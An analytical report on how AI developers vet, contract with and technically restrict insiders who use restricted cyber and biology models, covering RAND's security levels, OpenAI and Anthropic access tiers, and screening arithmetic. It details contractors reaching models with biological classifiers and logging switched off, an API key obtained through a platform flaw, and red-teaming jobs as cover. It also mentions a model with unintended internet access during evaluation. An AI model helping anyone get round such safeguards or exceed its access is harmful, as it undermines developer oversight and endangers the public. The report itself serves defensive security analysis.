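# Vetting, contracts and security against insider misuse of restricted AI models

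## Restricted AI models and the people who can reach them

A restricted AI model is a model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that its developer offers only to approved people or organisations. Developers restrict models whose abilities could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. To prevent misuse, they check who gets access, bind users with contracts and terms of service, and set technical limits on what users can do. These measures have to guard against approved users and anyone who obtains their logins, because these people are best placed to do harm with the model.

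Claude Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic launched in June 2026, is a clear example. Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which is on general release, but with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Those safeguards include classifiers, which are separate models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Ordinary customers therefore already use the same underlying model, but only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers can use it with some safeguards lifted.

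Developers hold back some models because finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or to break in through it. Anthropic kept an earlier model, Mythos Preview, off the general market because it could find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about) without human help. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company feared broad availability would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. In one test, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write working attack code for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

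Defenders want that ability too, and the public version's filters get in their way. Anthropic expects the filters to trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and admits that they will sometimes block harmless requests, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Someone who looks for software flaws all day will presumably trigger the filters far more often. OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. Even Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its models for anyone to download, at first let only selected security partners use its GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026).

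### What a developer can lose

The most direct loss is misuse through authorised access, in which somebody with permission to use the model asks it for help with an attack. The user obtains only the model's answers. The developer still runs the model, can keep a record of the conversation and can cut the user off, although by then the answers may already have helped the attack.

Theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, is worse because whoever copies them can run the model without the developer. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, singled out the weights because they condense the computing power, data and research that make a model expensive to develop. A thief avoids those costs but still needs machines to run the model, which RAND then put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture,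 but might be able to infer it from the weights. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that a thief can also strip out the safety training. Citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, RAND counted one, and perhaps two, leading models that had already leaked irretrievably.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, help a competent rival build its own model sooner, though they do not give a thief anything he can run. They are also very hard to guard. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces. An architecture is small enough to leave, in RAND's words, "in the mind of an engineer", and many more engineers need to know it than need access to the weights. Thiergart said that such a secret can be a couple of lines of code. She also recalled a Google engineer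 who had taken more than 500 documents on chip design.

A developer can guard well against one of these losses and poorly against another. Securing the weights does not stop a partner's employee from typing a dangerous request, and an engineer can leave with memorized secrets even if the developer logs every conversation with the model. Delaney and colleagues also list sabotage, in which an insider corrupts the training or the safety research of the next model. Sabotage requires access to the developer's own research systems, which few outsiders have.

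### Who has access

Employees get the strongest models first. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Delaney and colleagues. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Some can also reach training systems, source code and the weights, so employees can cause every kind of loss more easily than any other group.

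Data-labelling contractors rate, test and correct a model's answers, usually as workers for an outside vendor. They can put questions to a model but don't need access to its weights, so the danger from them is misuse. But there are many of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people reached Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms over eleven months in which the classifiers against biological weapons were not running on that traffic.

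Partner firms are the intended users of a restricted model. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyberdefenders, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and by June the company had announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The developer approves each organisation, but the model is used by that organisation's staff, whom the developer may never have met. Most use of this kind goes through an API, which lets software send requests to the model over the internet. A secret string called an API key gives access to it. RAND also considers the case in which a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. That organisation must then guard the model's weights too.

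Outside researchers and evaluators are a smaller group with unusual privileges. They may test a model before its release and with its cyber safeguards turned down, because the results would otherwise partly reflect the safeguards. After incidents in third-party testing environments, Anthropic asked every organisation that does this work to commit to a set of best practices, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

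Cloud hosts own and run the data centres where a model is kept, so their technicians and administrators can be near its weights without having an account to use it. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted even while in use, and is meant to stop the machine's operators from reading that data.

### Four threats

"Insider" in what follows means anyone with authorised access, including contractors, partners' staff and outside researchers. The four examples are invented.

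A *malicious insider* has legitimate access and chooses to abuse it. For example, a security engineer at a partner firm might pass every check, fall out with his employer a year later, and use the firm's restricted model to plan an attack on the firm. Someone who takes a bribe is also a malicious insider, because he could have refused.

An outsider can use a *stolen credential* to reach a restricted model. A credential is whatever proves to a system that a user is authorised, such as a password, an API key or a hardware key. For example, a programmer at a partner firm might leave an API key in code that she posts online. If a criminal finds the key and uses it, his requests look like hers in the developer's logs.

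The *coerced insider* has access and does not want to misuse it, but is under pressure to do so. For example, a foreign security service might tell a researcher that it knows where her parents live and that it wants answers to some questions.

An *agent planted by a state* seeks access on the state's orders. An intelligence service has a good engineer with a spotless record apply for a job at an AI company, or at one of its vendors, where the checks may be lighter. RAND calls this "candidate placement" and lists it with bribery and extortion among the ways to get a model's weights through people.

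### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and people from national security agencies, and catalogued 38 ways to gain access to model weights. It graded attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. The two scales match by definition, so an SL3 system is one that can probably withstand an OC3 attack.

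| Level | The attack | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | Amateur attempts, or wholly untargeted ones | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 / SL2 | Professional but opportunistic, with moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 / SL3 | Organised crime, or an attack from inside | Criminal hacking syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
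| OC4 / SL4 | Standard operations of leading state institutions, which can mount over 100 a year | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 / SL5 | Rare, top-priority operations tailored to one target | The most cyber-capable states |

Insiders therefore fall under OC3. RAND groups them with criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, guessed that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If her informal estimate, now a year and a half old, was right, most of them had not yet finished building defences against disgruntled employees, let alone spies.

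State operations are graded OC4 or OC5. The grade describes the operation, not the attacker, so the same intelligence agency may run an OC4 operation one month and an OC5 operation the next. Each grade also includes the capabilities of the grades below it, so a state can work through an insider as lesser attackers do. Two employees with the same access can therefore pose threats that are one level or more apart. An employee with a grudge is an OC3 threat, while one placed by a foreign intelligence service is backed by that service's tools and patience.

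RAND designed its security scales to address theft of model weights and explicitly excluded misuse of legitimate access. A company could reach SL5, the highest level, and a vetted partner could still ask its model for help with an attack.

### What each kind of safeguard can do

Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence on insider threats into means, motive and opportunity, and these categories also help distinguish safeguards. In vetting, the developer judges motive before granting access, and sometimes again later, by asking who the person is and what they want the model for. A contract also affects motive, because someone who breaks it can lose access or face a lawsuit. Technical controls, such as a cap on how much data can leave a network or a rule that two people must approve a sensitive action, reduce opportunity for everyone, honest or not.

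Vetting works best on people who already have something to hide. It does little to stop an engineer who turns malicious a year into the job, and an honest researcher who is later coerced will pass it. States prepare their agents for vetting, and a criminal who uses a stolen access key never goes through it.

Contracts have much the same gaps. The criminal signed nothing, the planted agent can escape the courts by going home, and a woman who fears for her parents will not care much about breaching terms. Contracts are still worth having because they can deter people with careers and savings that a court can reach, who are probably most of those with access.

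Technical controls have the great advantage that nobody has to judge a user's character, but they are hard to apply to a model that people need to use. A firm looking for flaws in its own software needs a model that finds flaws, and its requests look much like those of someone searching for flaws in another firm's software. Hardly anyone needs to copy the weights, and RAND notes that most uses do not require free access to read them. A developer can therefore tightly restrict access to the weights without hindering users. It has to be more permissive about questions and answers, so it relies mostly on vetting and contracts to prevent misuse during ordinary access.

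### How long a restriction has to hold

Other developers catch up with restricted models, and some publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download those models and remove their safeguards, and nobody can recall them. A restriction is therefore useful for roughly as long as the best open models lag behind the best closed ones.

For hacking, that time is about half a year. Epoch AI, a research group, gives this estimate in *Open-weight models*, dated 16 October 2026. It is based on Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reached a similar figure in July by a different method. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI, found that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, matched closed models four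 months older on 70 short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack through a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

In June 2026, Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for approved defenders. Five months later, in November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are free to download. The two models performed comparably on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

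The lag is shorter when measured by general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. But he compared it only with closed models that the public can use, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The cyber figures are the better guide to how long a restricted model stays ahead.

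A head start of half a year is long enough to be useful to defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models were openly available. But half a year is also short enough that leaks and delays matter a good deal. With a six-month head start, for example, defenders would lose five months of it if the weights leaked after one month, but only one month if they leaked after five. A two-month vetting procedure would use up a third of the head start for a defender waiting for access.

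A commentary in Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should put their effort into securing computer systems. That is hard to dispute over several years, at least for hacking. It is a weaker argument against a six-month restriction, which provides time to secure those systems. Each new model starts another restricted period, so the safeguards have to work continuously even though no single secret has to last long.

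These figures do not apply to biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. A software company can fix a flaw in weeks and send the fix to every customer, but nobody can do the same for human susceptibility to a pathogen. A restriction on help with biological weapons therefore has to hold for much longer than half a year, and everyone with access has to remain trustworthy for that long.

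## How partners and researchers are vetted

OpenAI opened an application process for outside users of its cyber models in February 2026 and added stricter tiers on top of it. Anthropic instead picked about 50 organisations itself in April and let security teams in general apply for its Mythos models only in October. The two schemes now look similar. Each company checks who applicants are and what they want the model for, and the approved tier determines which requests the model will answer. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that vetted defenders in Google's Fairwind Program can use Gemini 4 Argon without the cyber guardrails.

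### How Trusted Access for Cyber grew

A trusted access programme gives vetted users capabilities or looser safeguards that ordinary users do not get. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Defenders and attackers can send a model the same request, so OpenAI decided to consider who is asking as well as what they ask, according to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals went through an automated identity check, while teams that wanted more permissive models needed an invitation.

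By 14 April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers, whose members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The first participants included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI also gave the model to government institutes in the United States and Britain for evaluation, according to Tarre's *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (2026).

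OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what different access tiers allow, using a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write code that exploits the flaw. For a user with trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not aim it at a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then in preview with defenders of critical infrastructure, also built a tool to attack the live address. Such an attack is a legitimate test if the owner of the address has agreed to it and probably a crime if not, and checking the user's identity doesn't show whether the owner agreed.

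In August OpenAI introduced two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Red also covers simulated attacks. On 5 November the company released a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, initially only to selected Red customers, Shao reports. The model had helped researchers write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, including 588 that were previously unknown. OpenAI imposed extra identity and account-security requirements on these customers, and the model checks in with the company more often when a user asks for something high-risk, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*.

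OpenAI has a separate tier for governments, which it restricts to defensive work for an approved government mission, for government systems, or for infrastructure that a government has confirmed as protected. Contractors can use it only for that work. OpenAI has also offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to defend civilian infrastructure. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's use of its models at up to 300 billion tokens a month.

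### Applying to OpenAI

Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. OpenAI requires applicants to secure their accounts before it checks who they are. They register two secure sign-in methods, including at least one hardware key, and OpenAI turns off password login. This protects an approved account from a thief who has only a password, but it doesn't help OpenAI judge whether the person holding the key is trustworthy.

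The identity check comes next. It confirms that the applicant is a real adult, which should stop people who apply under invented names and makes it harder for someone who has been banned to return. The check does not reveal the applicant's intentions, so someone who plans to misuse the model will pass if their passport is genuine, as will someone whom a criminal is paying to apply.

OpenAI says a technical issue in its verification process affected some individual Blue accounts. It removed their access, apologised and told the holders to apply again. The company does not explain what the issue was, so it is unclear whether anybody unsuitable gained access.

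OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for organisations. The owner of the organisation's account applies for Blue or asks an OpenAI representative about Red. OpenAI may then ask for an intake form with details of the organisation, a contact person and the intended use. The person who submits the form shows government identification. Persona, an outside verification company, may also run a "Know Your Business" check, meant to confirm that the company is what it says it is. OpenAI reviews the application and decides on the tier, and the customer's administrator switches on access for chosen staff or projects.

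A business check can expose a company that does not exist. It is much weaker against a front company, since an intelligence service can register one and pay its taxes. Even if the company is honest, OpenAI still knows little about the people who work there.

An attacker can easily fake the stated use by copying the description of a real security team. It is still worth asking for, because OpenAI can compare it with the customer's later behaviour, and a false answer breaches the programme's terms. Finally, OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It does not explain how much each factor counts.

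### Who got into Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Open-source maintainers could apply through an existing programme, but Anthropic chose the other participants itself. It explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose the partners because their systems make up a very large part of what attackers everywhere can target.

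Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. A successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and for most, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company consulted the US government and its existing partners about the expansion.

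These are good reasons to think an organisation needs the model, but they have much less to do with whether its staff are trustworthy. A water company with old, fragile software badly needs help, for example, but its logins may also be easier to steal. The security requirements were presumably meant to address this, but some people still used Mythos Preview without authorisation.

Mythos 5 followed in June. Within days, a US export control directive barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic took the model offline. The government lifted the controls less than three weeks later, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations. By August, SecurityWeek reports, Anthropic and the government were widening access again, to critical-infrastructure organisations with strict security controls. So the US government has had a growing say in who gets these models.

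### Anthropic's current tiers

On 6 October Anthropic opened its Mythos models to applicants through an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Glasswing members moved into the highest of its three tiers and needed no new approval for current models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest Mythos model as available only through this program and a separate one for life scientists.

Restricted access is now open to many more people than it was in the spring. Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, with safeguards adjusted to the tier, and the lowest tier accepts individuals on ordinary paid plans. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an independent bug hunter must provide a government photo ID and a description of the work, and may also need to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

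| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations, governments | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work | Identity check and hardware key for individuals; possible business check for organisations |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-5.6 Cyber and fewer refusals on the strongest general models; GPT-6 Cyber needs another approval | Separate approval with stronger verification |
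| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals, organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity or business check; description of the work |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Evidence of past security work; statement that staff background checks are in place |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |

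For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently. A testing firm can cite an industry accreditation or public credit for a flaw it recently reported. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services, and a recent client reference or redacted report. An in-house team names its leader and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

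A record of past work is harder to fake than a statement of intent, since a front company would need real work to show. But it is mostly evidence of competence. An employee with a grudge can hold the same penetration-testing certificate as his colleagues, and he also benefits from his firm's good record.

Anthropic is unusually open about why it might refuse a real organisation. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risks that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to give access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These grounds address coercion, which an identity check does not detect. But they depend on the applicant's surroundings, so an honest firm may be refused because of its government. A researcher in an approved country may also still be open to pressure through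 relatives elsewhere.

### Access for biologists

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate process for biology, in which organisations apply to use its mainline models for legitimate life-science work. The applicant must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable affiliation and the authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research purpose must fit the institution's mission.

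It fits a university very well, but a university has thousands of people with different motives. OpenAI deals with this more directly here than in its cyber programme. It asks the institution to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks "where appropriate", and a named person responsible for watching for insider threats. The institution reports all of this itself, so a careless institution can give much the same answers as a careful one.

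OpenAI also has a *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for institutions that need a less restricted service. It is limited to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI directs those who need GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, to a separate application.

Anthropic also keeps biology separate. Life scientists apply through their own verification programme. Approval for cyber work does not loosen the biological safeguards, so a penetration tester does not gain help with pathogens through that approval.

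### Approved organisations, unexamined staff

In both cyber programmes, the developer approves an organisation and the organisation picks the users. Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person who applies on its behalf. An administrator can then add colleagues without a new application, up to the tier's user limit. In the two higher tiers, these colleagues must belong to the team named in the application, but Anthropic asks only for the team's approximate headcount. Defense Access has no default limit on users, and on a Team plan it covers everybody on the plan.

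OpenAI requires a lone researcher to show identification and buy a hardware key for Daybreak Blue. An engineer at an approved bank may get Red, which unlocks more dangerous help, after her employer assigns her the right role. Oddly, OpenAI's onboarding guide describes no identity check on her, although the bank must use single sign-on, which ties her access to her company login.

There is a decent argument for leaving the vetting of individuals to employers. A bank that has interviewed an engineer and worked with her for years probably knows more about her than OpenAI could learn from a passport, and it can dismiss her. Anthropic's higher tiers also require the organisation to state that it has background checks in place. But under this approach the developer depends on the employer's check, which may have been thorough, or a busy manager may have skipped it.

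The export directive in June showed how little a developer may know about its users. O'Connor and Roccia, in *Mythos*, attribute the worldwide shutdown to the impossibility of verifying nationality on every request in real time. Fable 5, which the directive also covered, had far too many public users to identify. But Mythos 5 was shut down too, even though Anthropic had approved its partner organisations one by one.

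### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose 50,000 people apply for access and 10 of them are hostile. The developer's check catches 80% of hostile applicants and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. It would stop 8 of the 10 hostile applicants and admit 2, while wrongly flagging about 500 innocent people. These numbers are illustrative, and neither company's programme pages give a catch rate.

So the check flags about 508 people, of whom only 8, or roughly one in 64, are hostile. Although the check is fairly accurate, a flagged person is almost certainly innocent because hostile people are so rare. The developer can turn away all 508 and lose 500 legitimate users, or investigate them one at a time. Reviewers who get used to clearing innocent people may also clear some of the 8 hostile ones.

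A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also catches 80% of hostile people, it would leave 0.4 of them on average instead of 2, while flagging nearly 500 more innocent people. But the two who passed the first check probably didn't pass by chance. They may have clean records and well-prepared stories, in which case a second look at the same records would miss them again.

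The size of the group matters as well. Let *q* be the chance that any one person is hostile, and *n* the number of people with access. Each person is harmless with probability 1 − *q*. If the people are independent of one another, all *n* are harmless with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of at least one hostile person is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

The table uses *q* = 0.0001, or one hostile person in 10,000, again only as an illustration. The last column shows the effect of a check that removes 80% of hostile people, which cuts *q* to 0.00002.

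| People with access | Chance of at least one hostile person | The same after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| 500 | 5% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 10% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 63% |

A group of 500 people is unlikely to include a hostile user, and the check makes that very unlikely. Even with the check, a group of 50,000 is more likely than not to include one. Anthropic's limit of 25 users per organisation keeps the risk at each one tiny, but 200 organisations with 25 users each would have 5,000 users in total.

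The formula assumes that hostile people turn up at random, which is reasonable for employees with grudges but a poor assumption for spies, because a state that wants a particular model will look for the organisation with the weakest hiring. Keeping the group small therefore gives less protection than the table suggests. The formula also gives only the chance that a hostile person is present, who might never attempt anything or might fail.

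OpenAI's claims about its checks are consistent with this arithmetic. It expects the checks, combined with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk of harm enough to let more defenders use riskier capabilities, though not to prevent all misuse. That seems right up to a point, since cutting the number of hostile users from 10 to 2 is well worth doing if other safeguards are in place to deal with the remaining 2.

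### Who gets shut out

The 500 wrongly flagged people in the example represent a real complaint. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Two private companies were deciding which competing security firms could use the best tools. Because those companies also sell the access, they have commercial reasons to favour some customers.

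OpenAI made a version of this objection in April, a week after Anthropic announced its chosen partners. It said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear criteria and automated checks. An automated identity check is fairer than lobbying, but it is also the kind of check that a hostile person with real documents passes most easily. OpenAI still decides case by case who gets access to its most capable cyber models.

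Opening applications has answered part of the complaint, but many legitimate defenders are still excluded. Independent researchers cannot apply for the offensive tiers at either company, regardless of skill. A small testing firm founded six months ago fails Anthropic's test for small firms unless it has an accreditation or similar proof. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI does not let its support staff override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but its reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. That delay matters because the head start may last only six months.

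O'Connor and Roccia go further and argue that restrictions slow defenders far more than attackers, who can turn to other models. They cite researchers who used a mid-tier open-weight model, with well-designed software around it, to find ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome. They also cite an open letter in which 76 security leaders asked the US government to lift the June directive. The letter is weaker evidence against vetting, because the directive cut off defenders who had already passed vetting. The best restricted models are also still months ahead of the open ones, so keeping them from attackers has some value. But the Chrome result suggests that a skilled attacker who is refused access loses less than the developers might hope.

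Defenders excluded from using a model can still receive its results. Anthropic lets approved firms apply to run a managed service, in which their own staff operate the model and the customer receives only a finished report or repaired code. Business customers can also have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. These services suit a hospital that wants its software fixed, but are of little use to an independent researcher who needs to direct the search herself.

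Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large projects like Glasswing. It would have less commercial interest in the outcome, but would face the same trade-off between excluding defenders and admitting attackers. In June Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. If 200,000 people got them, and one in 10,000 was hostile as in the example, about 20 hostile people would have access without screening, and about 4 with a check that caught 80% of them.

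## What happened when outside vendors did the vetting

Anthropic left the screening of its data-labelling contractors to the vendors that hired them. It disclosed two failures among these contractors in its *Risk Report* (2026), which was published on 14 August and covers events up to 15 July. One was the eleven months without biological filters, mentioned earlier. In the other, a few contractors obtained an API key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their work.

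### Eleven months without filters

In May 2025 Anthropic released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the contractors' human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges in that time, or roughly 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers, so they could ask whatever a paying customer could, but without the classifiers.

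A single setting caused the gap. When a blocking classifier detects a dangerous exchange, it normally stops the answer and records a flag so that a reviewer can look at the exchange later. The setting switched off the blocking. Anthropic intended it only for internal use, presumably because staff who test a model need to see its unfiltered answers. But the contractors' traffic carried the same setting, which also stopped flags from being recorded. Anything the classifiers would have caught "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", in Anthropic's words.

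The missing flags probably explain why the fault lasted so long. If the setting had turned off only the blocking, flags would have kept arriving from the contractors' platforms, and somebody would probably have asked why so many dangerous exchanges were going through. Instead, reviewers saw no flags, just as they would have if the filters had been working and every contractor had behaved well.

A blog post on the incident, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), proposes two remedies. One is to give logging its own switch. The other is to regularly send a known dangerous request through the system and check whether anything stops it. The second seems better because it would also expose faults nobody anticipated. One test from a contractor's account could have revealed the gap in its first week. But someone at Anthropic would have had to think of testing the contractors' platform, and the company's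 first risk report, in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

### How the vendors screened contractors

With the filters off, little except the models' own training and the vendors' hiring checks could stop a hostile contractor from getting a dangerous answer. Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for the less demanding of two chemical and biological threats, in which somebody tries to make a known kind of weapon rather than a new one. Anthropic said in a footnote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

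Vendors pay red-teamers to try to get dangerous answers out of a model, so the developer can fix the weaknesses they find. A red-teamer who asks how to grow a pathogen is doing his job, and his supervisor cannot tell from the question whether he also wants the answer for himself.

The vendors' checks may have been reasonable for the job as they understood it. A firm that hires thousands of people to rate a chatbot's answers would not normally look for would-be weapon-makers, especially if it believes the chatbot's filters will stop them. Better screening would also have had a limited effect. In the earlier illustration, a group of 50,000 was more likely than not to include a hostile person even after a fairly accurate check.

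Anthropic already had a sensible principle for this situation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 plan for loosening safeguards in certain cases, such as safety testing. The company would first assess how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its work was, and this vetting would act as a "compensating control" for the adjusted safeguards. Weaker filters would therefore require stronger vetting. The contractors worked without filters, and many vendors vetted them weakly. Because nobody had meant to relax the filters for the contractors, nobody had asked whether the vetting was strong enough to compensate.

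### The search for misuse

Because the flags did not exist, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message that people had typed during the affected period for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Where the flagged transcripts came from | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | 0 |
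| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations they read, but a handful were potentially "dual-use", meaning that the information could serve peaceful or harmful ends. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

This is decent evidence against casual misuse, since Sonnet 5 went through all the messages. It is much weaker evidence about a careful attacker, who would have taken a red-teaming job. His transcripts would have been among the 378, most of which staff did not read. If, for illustration, 5 of the 378 came from people who wanted the answers for themselves, and staff drew their 30 from the same group, they would have missed all 5 about two times in three. Any they did read would have looked like ordinary red-teaming.

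Staff also read only the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged, so they missed any dangerous ones it didn't flag. It judged what people had typed, but an innocent-looking question can draw a dangerous answer. Contractors had some 2,700 exchanges each, so a patient attacker could also have spread his questions out. Anthropic argues that requests towards a biological weapon may look harmless one at a time and reveal their purpose only together, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The search also covered only the transcripts that Anthropic had retained.

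Anthropic's main reassurance is that most of the conversations were short, whereas real help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. The commentator thezvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two steps, and a single conversation might get him past them. Anthropic's argument works well for a novice, who would need a lot of teaching, but badly for a trained biologist with one problem left to solve.

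The gap probably did not lead to serious harm. Very few people want to build such a weapon, and any who worked for a vendor would have had to discover that the filters were off. The vendors' screening adds little to this reassurance. The finding of no misuse also comes from Anthropic itself. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, has been able to request an outside review of its risk reports since April 2026, but did not request one for this report.

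Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk that its models posed in February from very low to low. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic's record elsewhere supports that worry. Filters that should have kept transcripts of a deceptive model out of its training data had the wrong settings for several model generations, and nobody noticed. thezvi also cites a model that had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, which Anthropic discovered only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look back. He is troubled by the mistakes and by how long they last and how widely they apply. A developer decides how carefully to vet people partly on the assumption that its other safeguards work, and here that assumption was wrong for most of a year.

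### The contractors' API key

The other failure happened on the same platforms. An outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026. The company then found that a few contractors employed by its labelling vendors had got hold of an API key through a flaw in a data-collection platform, and had used models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks. For roughly two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, which ran there without blocking classifiers against biological weapons.

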